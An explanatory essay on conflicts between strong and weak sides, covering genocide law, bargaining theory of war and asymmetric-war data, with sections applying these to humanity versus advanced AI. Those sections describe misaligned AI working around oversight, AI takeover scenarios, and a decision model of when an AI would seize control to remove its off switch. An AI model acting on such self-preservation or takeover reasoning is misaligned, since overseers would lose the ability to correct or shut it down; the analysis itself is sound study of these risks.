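# Conflict between strong and weak agents, and what it would take to destroy the weaker side

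## Defeat, subjugation, mass killing and extinction

In an asymmetric conflict, one side has far greater means of force than the other. Examples include an empire at war with a small kingdom and an army attacking villagers who have a few rifles. Some weaker sides buy peace, some lose and pay tribute for generations, some scatter into other countries, a few die out, and occasionally one wins.

Historians and lawyers have long asked whether a people or state that loses to a much stronger party will be destroyed by it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now ask this about humanity, with a future AI system as the stronger party. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "destroyed" to describe a beaten army, a scattered nation and an extinct species. Evidence that an army will lose is weak evidence that its nation will be scattered, and even weaker evidence that everyone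 in that nation will die.

### The scale of outcomes

Six outcomes cover most of the ground, from the mildest to the worst.

| Outcome | What happens to the weaker side | Test that separates it from the outcome above |
|---|---|---|
| Costly settlement | It gives up land, money or rights to stop or avoid fighting | (mildest outcome) |
| Defeat | It loses the ability to resist, whatever then happens to its members | Could it still fight if it refused the next demand? |
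| Subjugation or disempowerment | Its members survive but no longer govern themselves | Who decides what happens to them afterwards? |
| Mass killing | The stronger side intentionally kills a large number of non-combatants | Does the stronger side set out to kill people who are not fighting, and in large numbers? |
| Destruction of the group as a group | It stops carrying on as a people, though many members may live | Will there be a next generation that belongs to it? |
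| Extinction | Every member dies | Is anyone left who could rebuild it? |

A winner that disarms the loser and leaves has defeated it without subjugating it. Subjugation means the winner stays in charge, often because it wants tribute or labour. Writers on AI use "disempowerment" for the corresponding condition of humanity, in which humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Disempowerment need not involve tribute, labour or even hardship.

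These outcomes are listed in order of severity, but a conflict need not pass through them in sequence. An army can massacre civilians before it has defeated its enemy. Nor does one outcome make the next likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization, that collapse does not imply extinction, and that anyone who claims the worse result must argue for it separately.

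One policy can lead to several of these outcomes. Elimination means removing a group from a territory by killing, expulsion or forced absorption into another population. Depending on the method, it may leave many refugees, end the group as a people, or kill all its members.

### How a people can end while its members live

The fullest attempt to define the destruction of a group comes from law. Schabas, in *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, traces the word "genocide" to Raphael Lemkin's book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, which came out in late 1944. Four years later the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948). Genocide, under its Article II, is any of five acts when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or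 in part:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part
- taking measures to prevent births within the group
- forcibly moving its children to another group

Preventing births or moving children to another group can destroy a people without killing anyone, because a people lasts only as long as new members replace those who die. If there are no births, or if the children grow up as members of another people, the group ends within about a lifetime, even if every member dies of old age. Dispersal can do the same more slowly. Families scattered among much larger populations marry outside the group, their children speak the local language, and after some generations their descendants may no longer consider themselves members.

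The law does not treat all of this as genocide. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), from a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia, says that attacking people because they belong to a group is genocide only if the attacker also aims to destroy the group. A plan to make a region ethnically uniform is not in itself such an aim, because removing a group from a region differs from destroying it. The judges also found conclusive evidence that the historical, cultural and religious heritage of the Bosnian Muslims was deliberately destroyed, but held that this falls outside the five acts that can constitute genocide. Schabas's *Genocide and the International Court of Justice* quotes the European Court of Human Rights, which describes a similarly narrow reading in the case law of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where only physical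 or biological destruction counts. Wider readings exist, but under the narrow one, what a historian considers the end of a people may not legally be genocide.

A court can find genocide even when most of the group survives. The Genocide Convention covers an intent to destroy a group "in part", and the International Court of Justice requires that part to be substantial enough to matter to the group as a whole. About 40,000 Muslims, a small share of Bosnia's Muslims, were living in the town of Srebrenica before Bosnian Serb forces captured it in July 1995. The forces then killed over 7,000 of the men, and the court held that this was genocide. It also accepted that there had been massive killings elsewhere in Bosnia, mostly of Muslims, but did not find that these were genocide because it was not convinced that the killers intended to destroy the group.

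The court's judgment of 19 November 2026 on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, shows even more clearly that a state can commit genocide while killing a small share of a group. By nine votes to six, the judges held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. NPR's *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports their estimate that around 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State before the army's operations of 2017 and that around 10,000 died violently during those operations. That is a little over 1.2 percent. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* reports that more than 740,000 fled to Bangladesh, where the camps now hold more than 1.2 million people.

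The judges found that Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya, although Myanmar said that it was fighting insurgents. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the evidence against Myanmar's account: soldiers singled out the Rohingya, attacked children, used sexual violence and did all this systematically, and the state imposed measures to prevent births. The judges decided that neither counter-insurgency nor forced displacement could reasonably explain this conduct. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that, in law, a government can intend to destroy a people while also pursuing a military aim, a point that matters well beyond Myanmar.

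Because the crime of genocide depends on intent, it can be complete even if the group survives. The Rohingya have suffered mass killing and expulsion by a state that meant to destroy a substantial part of them, but they still exist as a people.

### Why a huge death toll is still short of extinction

Extinction is the death of every member of a group or species, with no survivors to rebuild it. For humanity that is a much harder thing to bring about than the death of almost everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND who led a study of whether AI could kill all humans, gives the arithmetic in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. With the world population of 8.2 billion that the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects for July 2026, the sum is

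8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000.

An event that killed all but one person in 10,000 would leave about 820,000 people, roughly the number of Rohingya who lived in northern Rakhine before 2017. If only one person in a million survived, 8,200 would be left. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

Survival also depends on how those 8,200 people are distributed. If they were spread evenly across the world's population, a city of ten million would have ten survivors, who might well starve or never meet anyone else. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes an extinction-level catastrophe as one that kills virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live and leaves the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Survivors would probably not be spread evenly, however. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves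 once a species-ending pandemic is under way, so whole villages might survive together, which would give them a far better start than ten strangers in a city.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter test, under which humans are extinct only when no living member of the species remains. A population that could no longer have children would not yet count as extinct, because surviving technology might restore that ability. The two tests usually lead to the same result eventually, but they can differ for decades. Neither test counts a catastrophe that kills billions as extinction if a viable population survives. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once.

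### Why artificial intelligence has made the question current

Most of the AI systems at issue do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence means one that does it far better than people can. Developers train such systems on data and feedback instead of writing out every rule of their behaviour, so a system may become misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans.

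ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that a capable AI system with the wrong goal might treat human oversight as an obstacle and work around it, and might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for whether people survive. The system would not need to hate people or be conscious to do this.

Humanity as a whole has never faced an opponent that outmatched it the way an empire outmatches a small kingdom. A growing number of leading AI researchers think AGI is feasible within decades or even years, which would make such an opponent at least conceivable. In 2023 many prominent technologists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though others in the field consider extinction from AI highly unlikely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that advanced systems may be misaligned and "choose to seize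 power for themselves". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that goes much further. Its members hold that once someone activates a superintelligence without solving the alignment problem, nobody can regain control of it. They expect it to divert resources away from human use sooner or later, ending civilization and probably all human life.

"Existential risk", like "destroyed", can mean something other than extinction. In the usual definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future. A world of healthy people under permanent AI rule could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. A ten percent estimate of existential risk may include such outcomes, so the risk that everyone dies may be lower. Some surveys of AI researchers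 also combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question.

### Whether they fight, who wins, and what the winner does

The step from "a stronger party and a weaker party are in conflict" to "the weaker party is destroyed" contains three separate questions. Do the sides fight at all, or do they settle? If they fight, who wins? And what does the winner do next? The chance that the weaker side is destroyed through conflict is a product:

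P(fight) × P(stronger side wins, given a fight) × P(winner destroys loser, given that it has won).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a fight is 0.9 and that the stronger side wins 99 times in 100. If winners destroy losers one time in ten, the probability that the stronger side destroys the weaker in a fight is about 0.09. If they do so nine times in ten, it is about 0.80. Even a perfect argument about military strength would hardly narrow that range, because strength mostly affects who wins. The formula also leaves out cases where the stronger side kills the weaker without a fight, for instance by using up the land or water that the weaker side lives on. That risk has to be added separately.

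Public arguments about AI often treat these questions as one. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk into chains of steps. In the largest pessimistic family, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, AI systems become far more capable than humans, pursue goals that have no place for humans, and so compete against, override or displace humanity, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". Overriding someone means winning a dispute with them. Killing even one person takes something more, let alone killing eight billion, and "extinction or catastrophic harm" covers most of the scale of outcomes.

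Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, by which he means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He sets aside whether AI systems would attack and why. He argues that AI systems with merely human skills could outnumber people, gather more resources and coordinate with one another. These are good reasons to think that such systems might win, but they have little bearing on whether the winners would kill, enslave or contain people, which his definition treats as a single outcome. Grouping these fates together doesn't undermine his purpose, since he wanted readers to take the possibility of losing seriously and any of them would be terrible. But his argument doesn't show that defeat would lead to extinction.

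The interval between victory and destruction can be long. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which everyone dies, a group of AGI systems that run companies comes to dominate the world. Humans who accept the group's rule fight a global war against those who reject it, and win with AGI help. A large part of humanity dies in battle. The survivors live rather pleasantly under AI control, because the systems find it useful to keep them entertained. The systems begin to use living things, including humans, as raw material only after they have secretly built enough robots to run an economy without people. The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but the decisive change in its plot has to come when the systems stop needing people, which is after they win the war.

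Srebrenica is a real and much faster case. The International Court of Justice agreed with the Yugoslavia tribunal that the intent to destroy was not established until about 12 or 13 July 1995, after the town had fallen. Before that, the Bosnian Serb forces had first planned to shrink the enclave, and later to take it.

The three questions affect one another. People have little reason to surrender if they expect the winner to kill them, but they may give in without a battle if they expect to pay a tax and go on living. Whether there is a fight therefore depends partly on what the stronger side would do after a victory, or on what the weaker side believes it would do.

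## Why unequal sides fight when a settlement would cost less

Small nations sometimes fight empires, even though war harms the winner too. It kills soldiers, uses up money and often destroys part of what the winner fought for. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that result in advance and avoid these losses. Such an agreement should be easiest to reach when the sides are very unequal, since there is little doubt about who would win.

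Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this puzzle in the form that later writers have mostly used. He accepts that leaders can be irrational, and that some start wars because other people will bear the losses. He sets both explanations aside and asks why two sides that weigh the losses correctly would still fight.

### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. Call the whole prize 1 and A's share x, so that B gets 1 − x. Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole prize, and the sides pay costs a and b whoever wins. On average, then, a war is worth

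p − a to A, and 1 − p − b to B.

A prefers a settlement to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if x is less than p + b. Any division between those two points is better for both sides than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The range is a + b wide, which is the amount the war would waste. As long as war wastes something, both sides should prefer some deal to fighting, however unequal they are.

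Suppose A is much stronger than B and would win a war over a prize worth 1 with probability 0.9, and that the war would do damage worth 0.05 to A and 0.08 to B. Fighting is then worth 0.85 to A and 0.02 to B, so any split that gives B between 0.02 and 0.15 of the prize is better for both sides than war.

None of these splits is generous to B. Fearon shows that if A knows B's costs and can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, A will leave B with the least it would accept. Here that is about a fiftieth of the prize, which B accepts rather than fight.

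A will concede at most 1 − p + a, which shrinks towards zero as A's chance of winning rises and its costs fall. If B's cost stays at 0.08, the figures are as follows.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of war | Most that A will concede | Least that B will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |

Once A's chance of winning reaches 0.99, fighting has a negative expected value for B, so B would rather give up the whole prize. If nothing else goes wrong, a huge advantage should therefore lead the weaker side to surrender rather than fight. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so A's cost falls if fighting becomes less costly in absolute terms or if A values the prize more.

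The model assumes that leaders don't seek risk and that the sides can divide the prize. A leader who would rather gamble on all or nothing than take a certain half may prefer war, though Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this (Hitler is his possible exception). A throne or a holy city looks hard to divide, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the sides could draw lots for it with the same odds as the war. Both would expect to do better that way because they would avoid the battles. However, whoever lost the draw would still have an army and might fight rather than accept the result.

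### Bluffing

Suppose now that A does not know B's cost of fighting. It may be 0.08, as before, or only 0.01, in which case B will refuse anything below 0.09. A thinks these equally likely. If A offers 0.09, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.91. If A offers 0.02, B accepts only if its cost is 0.08. A then gets 0.98 half the time and a war worth 0.85 the other half, an average of 0.915. The lower offer is slightly better for A, even though it carries a 50% chance of war.

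A side with little to lose from war will take bigger risks. If A's cost of war falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the low offer is worth making even when A sees only a one-in-four chance that B is soft.

A learns nothing when B claims to be tough, because a soft B would gain by making the same claim. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince an opponent, a government usually has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army, and this can itself make war more likely.

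Strength is as hard to prove as resolve. Before their war with Japan in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without ruining it.

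A weak side may even choose a war it expects to lose. Fearon mentions the Finns against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. By making conquest difficult, a small nation can gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, which may be worth more to it than the concession it could get today.

Powell thinks that uncertainty about the other side accounts poorly for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of the other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Uncertainty also doesn't fit the case of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular dispute became a war is rather like explaining why a coin came up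 heads.

### Promises that a rising power will break

Powell puts more weight on commitment problems. A settlement can fail even when both sides know everything about each other, because one of them will later have the means and motive to break it.

In a simple example, two sides compete for a prize worth 1 in each of eleven periods, and a war would decide who gets all the remaining prizes. The sides are evenly matched today, but one is declining. If the declining side fights now, it can expect half of the eleven prizes, or 5.5, minus 0.1 lost in the fighting, for a total of 5.4.

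If the declining side waits, its rival will have a 0.95 chance of winning a war from the second period onwards. Ten prizes will then remain. The rival could expect 9.5 of them from a war, less a cost of 0.05, so it will accept no less than 9.45. That leaves at most 0.55 for the declining side. Even if the rival gives up the whole first prize to delay war, the declining side gets no more than 1.55 by waiting.

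So the declining side attacks, even though both sides would do better by sharing every prize equally, which is worth 5.5 to each. The rival would gladly promise this today, but both sides know it would break the promise in the second period.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when a side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds what peace would save. If each side would lose 0.1 from an immediate war, peace saves 0.2 in total. The amount that the rival can secure by force rises by 4.05, from 5.4 to 9.45, which is far more than the saving, so war follows. Fearon adds that the declining side may fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

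An advantage in striking first can also rule out a settlement, and much faster, because a side that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. If fighting costs the two sides 0.05 and 0.08, no split of the prize can keep both from attacking once A's chance of victory is more than 0.13 higher when it attacks first than when B does. Fearon doubts that this often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then.

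Gradual shifts in power are less likely to cause war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the sides bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If power changes smoothly with land, the weaker side never fights, even though each demand will be followed by another, because each is just small enough to be worth accepting. In the simplest case, where a side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the stronger side takes the land piece by piece until its opponent has none left. War can break out in this model only if power jumps, as it might when one side gains a mountain pass.

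Powell also describes a motive for attack that requires no shift in power. Guarding against an enemy costs money every year, and a single war might end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but he thought its cost might force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

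### Treaties and battles in North America

*Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, applies similar reasoning to the long and increasingly unequal conflict between white settlers and Native Americans. Early settlers often negotiated for land, while later ones relied much more on force. The paper attributes this shift largely to a change in who fought and who paid for the fighting. Early settlers who wanted their neighbours' land generally had to fight for it themselves, in local militias. Once the United States had a larger standing army, after the Mexican War and the Civil War, settlers could call on soldiers funded by taxpayers elsewhere. Taking land by force then demanded less of the settlers, and battles became more common.

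This fits Fearon's model only in part. When the strong side's costs of war fall, it will concede less, which by itself implies harsher treaties rather than more battles. For war to follow, bargaining also has to fail. Lower costs encourage the strong side to make harsher offers, and some of those will meet a tougher opponent than expected. The government's promises were also hard to believe, because the settler population kept growing and the government would soon be strong enough to demand a new treaty. It also often could not or would not keep its own citizens behind the agreed line.

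Another explanation, which Fearon sets aside, is that a war can benefit the people who push for it even if it is wasteful for their country. Settlers who pressed for war, for example, did not bear most of its cost. Anderson and McChesney's evidence cannot fully separate these causes, and governments also enlarge armies because they are already fighting. But it does suggest that treating "the stronger side" as a single agent is risky, because the people who choose war may face very different costs from the country as a whole.

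### Humans against AI systems of similar strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's and are roughly as powerful as humanity. These systems would not need a government to go to war, because loosely organised systems could fight something more like a civil war. Goldstein argues that the usual causes of peace might well be absent.

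Humans and AIs may fail to reach a settlement because it is hard to judge who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. Even familiar weapons are hard to assess, since a biological weapon may do nothing to a computer.

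Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal, because two equally uncertain sides might still agree on each side's odds of winning. But he gives reasons to expect disagreement. People and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, either may bluff, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may be certain of winning. In Fearon's model, people that confident would concede no more than their own cost of fighting.

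Goldstein's argument about shifting power is stronger, because it doesn't depend on either side making a mistake. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and systems that help build their successors could speed this up. Humanity is then in the same position as the declining side in the example with eleven prizes. It has a reason to attack early, so AI systems that foresee this have a reason to attack first.

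Some of the likely disputes would also be about power itself. AI systems would lose much of their ability to enforce the rest of the bargain if they accepted an off switch, as would people if they granted the systems a right to improve themselves. Goldstein's main remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities, which is at least the right kind of response to a commitment problem. Fearon observes that a rising power may gain by limiting its own strength if this saves it from attack.

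Goldstein's third cause of war concerns how far the fighting goes. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can coordinate without talking if one option, called a focal point, stands out. For example, if several people will win a prize by all naming the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. Enemies can similarly limit a war by stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas, because each expects the other to recognise the same limit.

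Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side can expect to do better by limiting the war only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

Conflicts between humans and AI systems may lack the familiar boundaries that limit wars between humans. Armies spare enemy civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but AI systems may have no civilians. They may also have no cities or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without endangering residents. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to recognise.

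This comes closer to mass killing than anything else in the bargaining literature, because the missing limits are those that protect non-combatants. But their absence doesn't give either side a motive to exterminate the other. Goldstein describes total war as an attempt to defeat the enemy by incapacitating it completely. Such a war could kill an enormous number of people without anyone aiming at extinction.

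Goldstein also limits his argument to a middle range of AI power. Systems much weaker than humanity would pose little risk. He thinks strategic models stop applying to vastly stronger systems, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap widens. How much his argument matters therefore depends heavily on how long AI stays in the middle range. Rapid self-improvement, which Goldstein counts as a cause of war, would shorten that period.

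### When an AI system would gain by seizing control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI system would do better by taking control from its overseers than by working under them. In his model the system earns a reward at every step, which can be set at 1. While it cooperates, its overseers shut it down with probability q at each step. It can end that risk for good by taking over, at a one-off cost C. The system is somewhat impatient, so it values a reward one step away at only γ times a reward now, where γ is less than 1. Takeover pays if

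C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The first term is the value of running freely after a takeover, and the second is the value of continuing under the threat of shutdown. For a patient system with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, these are 99 and 50.25, so it would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the off switch. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up only about 3.74. A very short-sighted system would not attempt a takeover.

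Saklakov then considers overseers who understand these incentives. He argues that if the system would lose nothing by taking over, the overseers will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible.

That conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that the patient system's attempt would fail half the time, and that failure meant shutdown. Takeover would then be worth less than cooperating (49.5 compared with 50.25), even before subtracting any losses from the attempt.

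The model also doesn't allow for bargaining. If takeover carried a penalty of 10 for the patient system, its overseers could make cooperation slightly more attractive by cutting the risk of shutdown from 1 percent per step to 0.12 percent. So a settlement of the kind Fearon describes exists. Powell's question is whether it would last, since the overseers could raise the risk again whenever they liked, and the system might later face a smaller penalty for takeover.

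Takeover in Saklakov's model only means that humans can no longer switch the system off, so it amounts to disempowerment.

### What the winner does with the prize

In these models a war ends when one side wins. Fearon gives the winner its favourite division of the prize. Powell describes the losing state as "eliminated", meaning only that it has lost all its territory. The winner's payoff is the same whether the losers become subjects, flee or die, because neither model includes how survivors could harm or help the winner.

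Whether the weaker side fights also depends on what it would have to surrender. A people that surrenders a province can live somewhere else, but if the prize is everything they need to stay alive, they have little to lose by fighting, even at odds of a thousand to one. The stronger side gains from accepting a surrender only because it avoids the cost of war. When that cost falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the stronger side has much less reason to make peace, but the lower cost doesn't give it a reason to kill anyone.

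Commitment problems might explain why unequal sides fight, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing accounts of them are incomplete because they don't explain why fighting would cure the distrust that started it. This is a serious gap, since a beaten enemy may recover and its promises are no more reliable than before. Killing every member of the losing side would remove the threat, but the winner could also disarm them, occupy their land or scatter them, and a very one-sided victory makes all of these easier. To choose between them, the winner would have to compare what it would take to guard the survivors with what it would take to kill them, and decide how much they are worth to it alive.

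## How wars between strong and weak sides have ended

Stronger armies usually win, but less reliably than you would expect from their numbers. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) lists 197 asymmetric wars from 1800 to 1998. The stronger side failed to win nearly 30 percent of them, including Russia's war with Japan in 1904–05.

### How often the weaker side wins

To decide which wars were asymmetric, Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's total, because powerful states usually have other commitments, and includes the war if the halved total is still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. The American advantage was therefore

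(194,000,000 × 2,500,000 ÷ 2) ÷ (19,000,000 × 256,000) ≈ 50.

Adding the allies that sent combat troops brings it to about 53.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers exaggerates the gap between the two sides. The United States had roughly ten times as many people as North Vietnam and ten times as many soldiers. A country with 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent would reach the threshold of five. Many of these wars were therefore only moderately unequal. The measure also ignores weapons.

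The definition of winning also favors the weaker side, because stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, count as losses for the stronger side. The following results from the list are sorted by the year each war began and leave out one war with no recorded outcome.

| Wars that began in | Number of wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
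| 1850–99 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–49 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–98 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

A weak party deciding whether to fight shouldn't take 30 percent as its chance of success. The list covers only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it leaves out peoples who surrendered at once and peoples whom a stronger side killed before they could raise an army. If Fearon's bargaining model is roughly right, the weak parties that fight tend to be those with a good plan, unusual determination or nothing to lose, and most of the others give in without fighting.

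### Why large states give up

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. Between 1946 and 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 men to fight the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, but still had to leave. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) tried to explain how this could happen when France still had overwhelmingly greater conventional military power.

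Mack starts with what each side stood to lose. The Vietminh could not invade France, so the French state would survive whatever happened in Indochina, while the Vietnamese faced occupation. He called the war "total" for the Vietnamese and "limited" for France. A government fighting for national survival can put the war before everything else, but in a limited war the army has to compete with other claims on public money. Taxes rise, conscripts die, and people at home begin to ask what the war is for. The guerrillas can win without destroying the opposing army, by staying in the field and inflicting losses and expense until the other government's political support runs out.

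In this account, battles matter mainly through their effect on the stronger side's domestic politics. The Vietminh's victory at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but it destroyed the French government's ability to send more. In 1968 the Vietnamese communists suffered terrible losses in the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, yet the US government refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men. In Algeria, French troops broke the rebel organisation in the capital, using torture on a large scale, and France still gave up the country within four years. Joes makes a similar point about South Vietnam in *Recapturing the Essentials of Counterinsurgency*: American forces beat the Vietcong guerrillas, but North Vietnam's regular army later conquered the country.

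France and the United States still had their armies and could have sent more troops, so they were not defeated in the sense of losing the ability to resist. At the peak of the ground war, less than a quarter of one percent of Americans were serving in Vietnam.

Mack also describes cases where his mechanism fails. Soviet forces quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Soviet leaders believed their own security was at stake. Settlers are another exception. White Rhodesians could not withdraw from the war and go home, because Rhodesia was their home. Mack expected settlers who broke away from the mother country to be harder to beat than the mother country itself, even though it was far more powerful, because almost nothing would restrain the settlers' use of force.

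The weaker side's stakes can also vary. Most people in Nazi-occupied Europe saw surrender as more viable than resistance, at least until Germany began to lose. Communists often led the resistance, and Mack notes that for them surrender meant extermination.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a strong state may care intensely about a distant war. Britain fought the Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers of two small southern African republics, because it had convinced itself that its empire depended on the sea route past the Cape. He also points out that strong states fail far more often now than they used to. A large advantage in power would not explain this change, because if it makes a state less determined, it should have done so in 1850 as much as in 1950.

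### Matched and mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends most on how the two sides' strategies interact. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. A side using an indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians.

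The stronger side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides used the same approach, since nothing reduced its advantage, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69, which gives the political pressures that Mack describes time to build.

The 63 percent comes from only 22 wars, 14 of which the stronger side failed to win. Mismatched strategies also don't explain much of the change over time, because the list marks only seven of the 23 failures since 1950 as mismatches. Coding errors may account for some of this, since the article describes the American war in Vietnam as a mismatch but its list marks it as a match. But other explanations for the trend deserve at least as much attention. Arreguín-Toft mentions one of them, the spread of fairly modern small arms to poorer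 countries, which made conquest and occupation harder.

His account is more persuasive on why guerrilla warfare sometimes fails. Guerrillas avoid pitched battles, so they can't protect their farms and families and must rely on the enemy to show some restraint. After the British captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Their trust in British restraint persuaded them to fight a guerrilla war. The British won after holding Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the soldiers killed on both sides combined.

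Many writers on guerrilla war believe that indiscriminate violence fails because it drives civilians towards the rebels. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses the Boer War to examine when such violence succeeds. A stronger side can also remove the guerrillas' hiding places. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859, and broke their resistance after clearing enough of Chechnya's forest to bring heavy artillery up to their mountain strongholds.

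### When governments turn to mass killing

Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the sea they swim in. Guerrillas depend on civilians for supplies, so a government that can't defeat them directly has a strong incentive to attack the civilians instead. In *Draining the Sea*, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) tested this idea on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and concluded that it is often a calculated military strategy.

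In guerrilla wars, mass killing was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong, active civilian support or posed a major military threat. Causation may also run the other way, because killing civilians pushes survivors into the resistance. Still, people in these wars were in the most danger when their side was strong enough to frighten the government but too weak to protect them, which is evidence against a simple rule that the weaker a people is, the more likely its enemy is to kill it.

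Guerrilla warfare may be a weaker side's best chance of avoiding defeat, but it may also give the enemy its strongest military reason for killing civilians. A people that does not resist removes that reason, though the enemy may still have others. Kalyvas (2016) notes that Valentino's wider work treats counter-guerrilla killing as one of three types of mass killing, alongside communist and ethnic mass killing.

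### What happens to the people when a state dies

A state can disappear without most of its people being harmed. According to Fazal's *State Death*, nearly half of the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Not all of those states had their populations destroyed.

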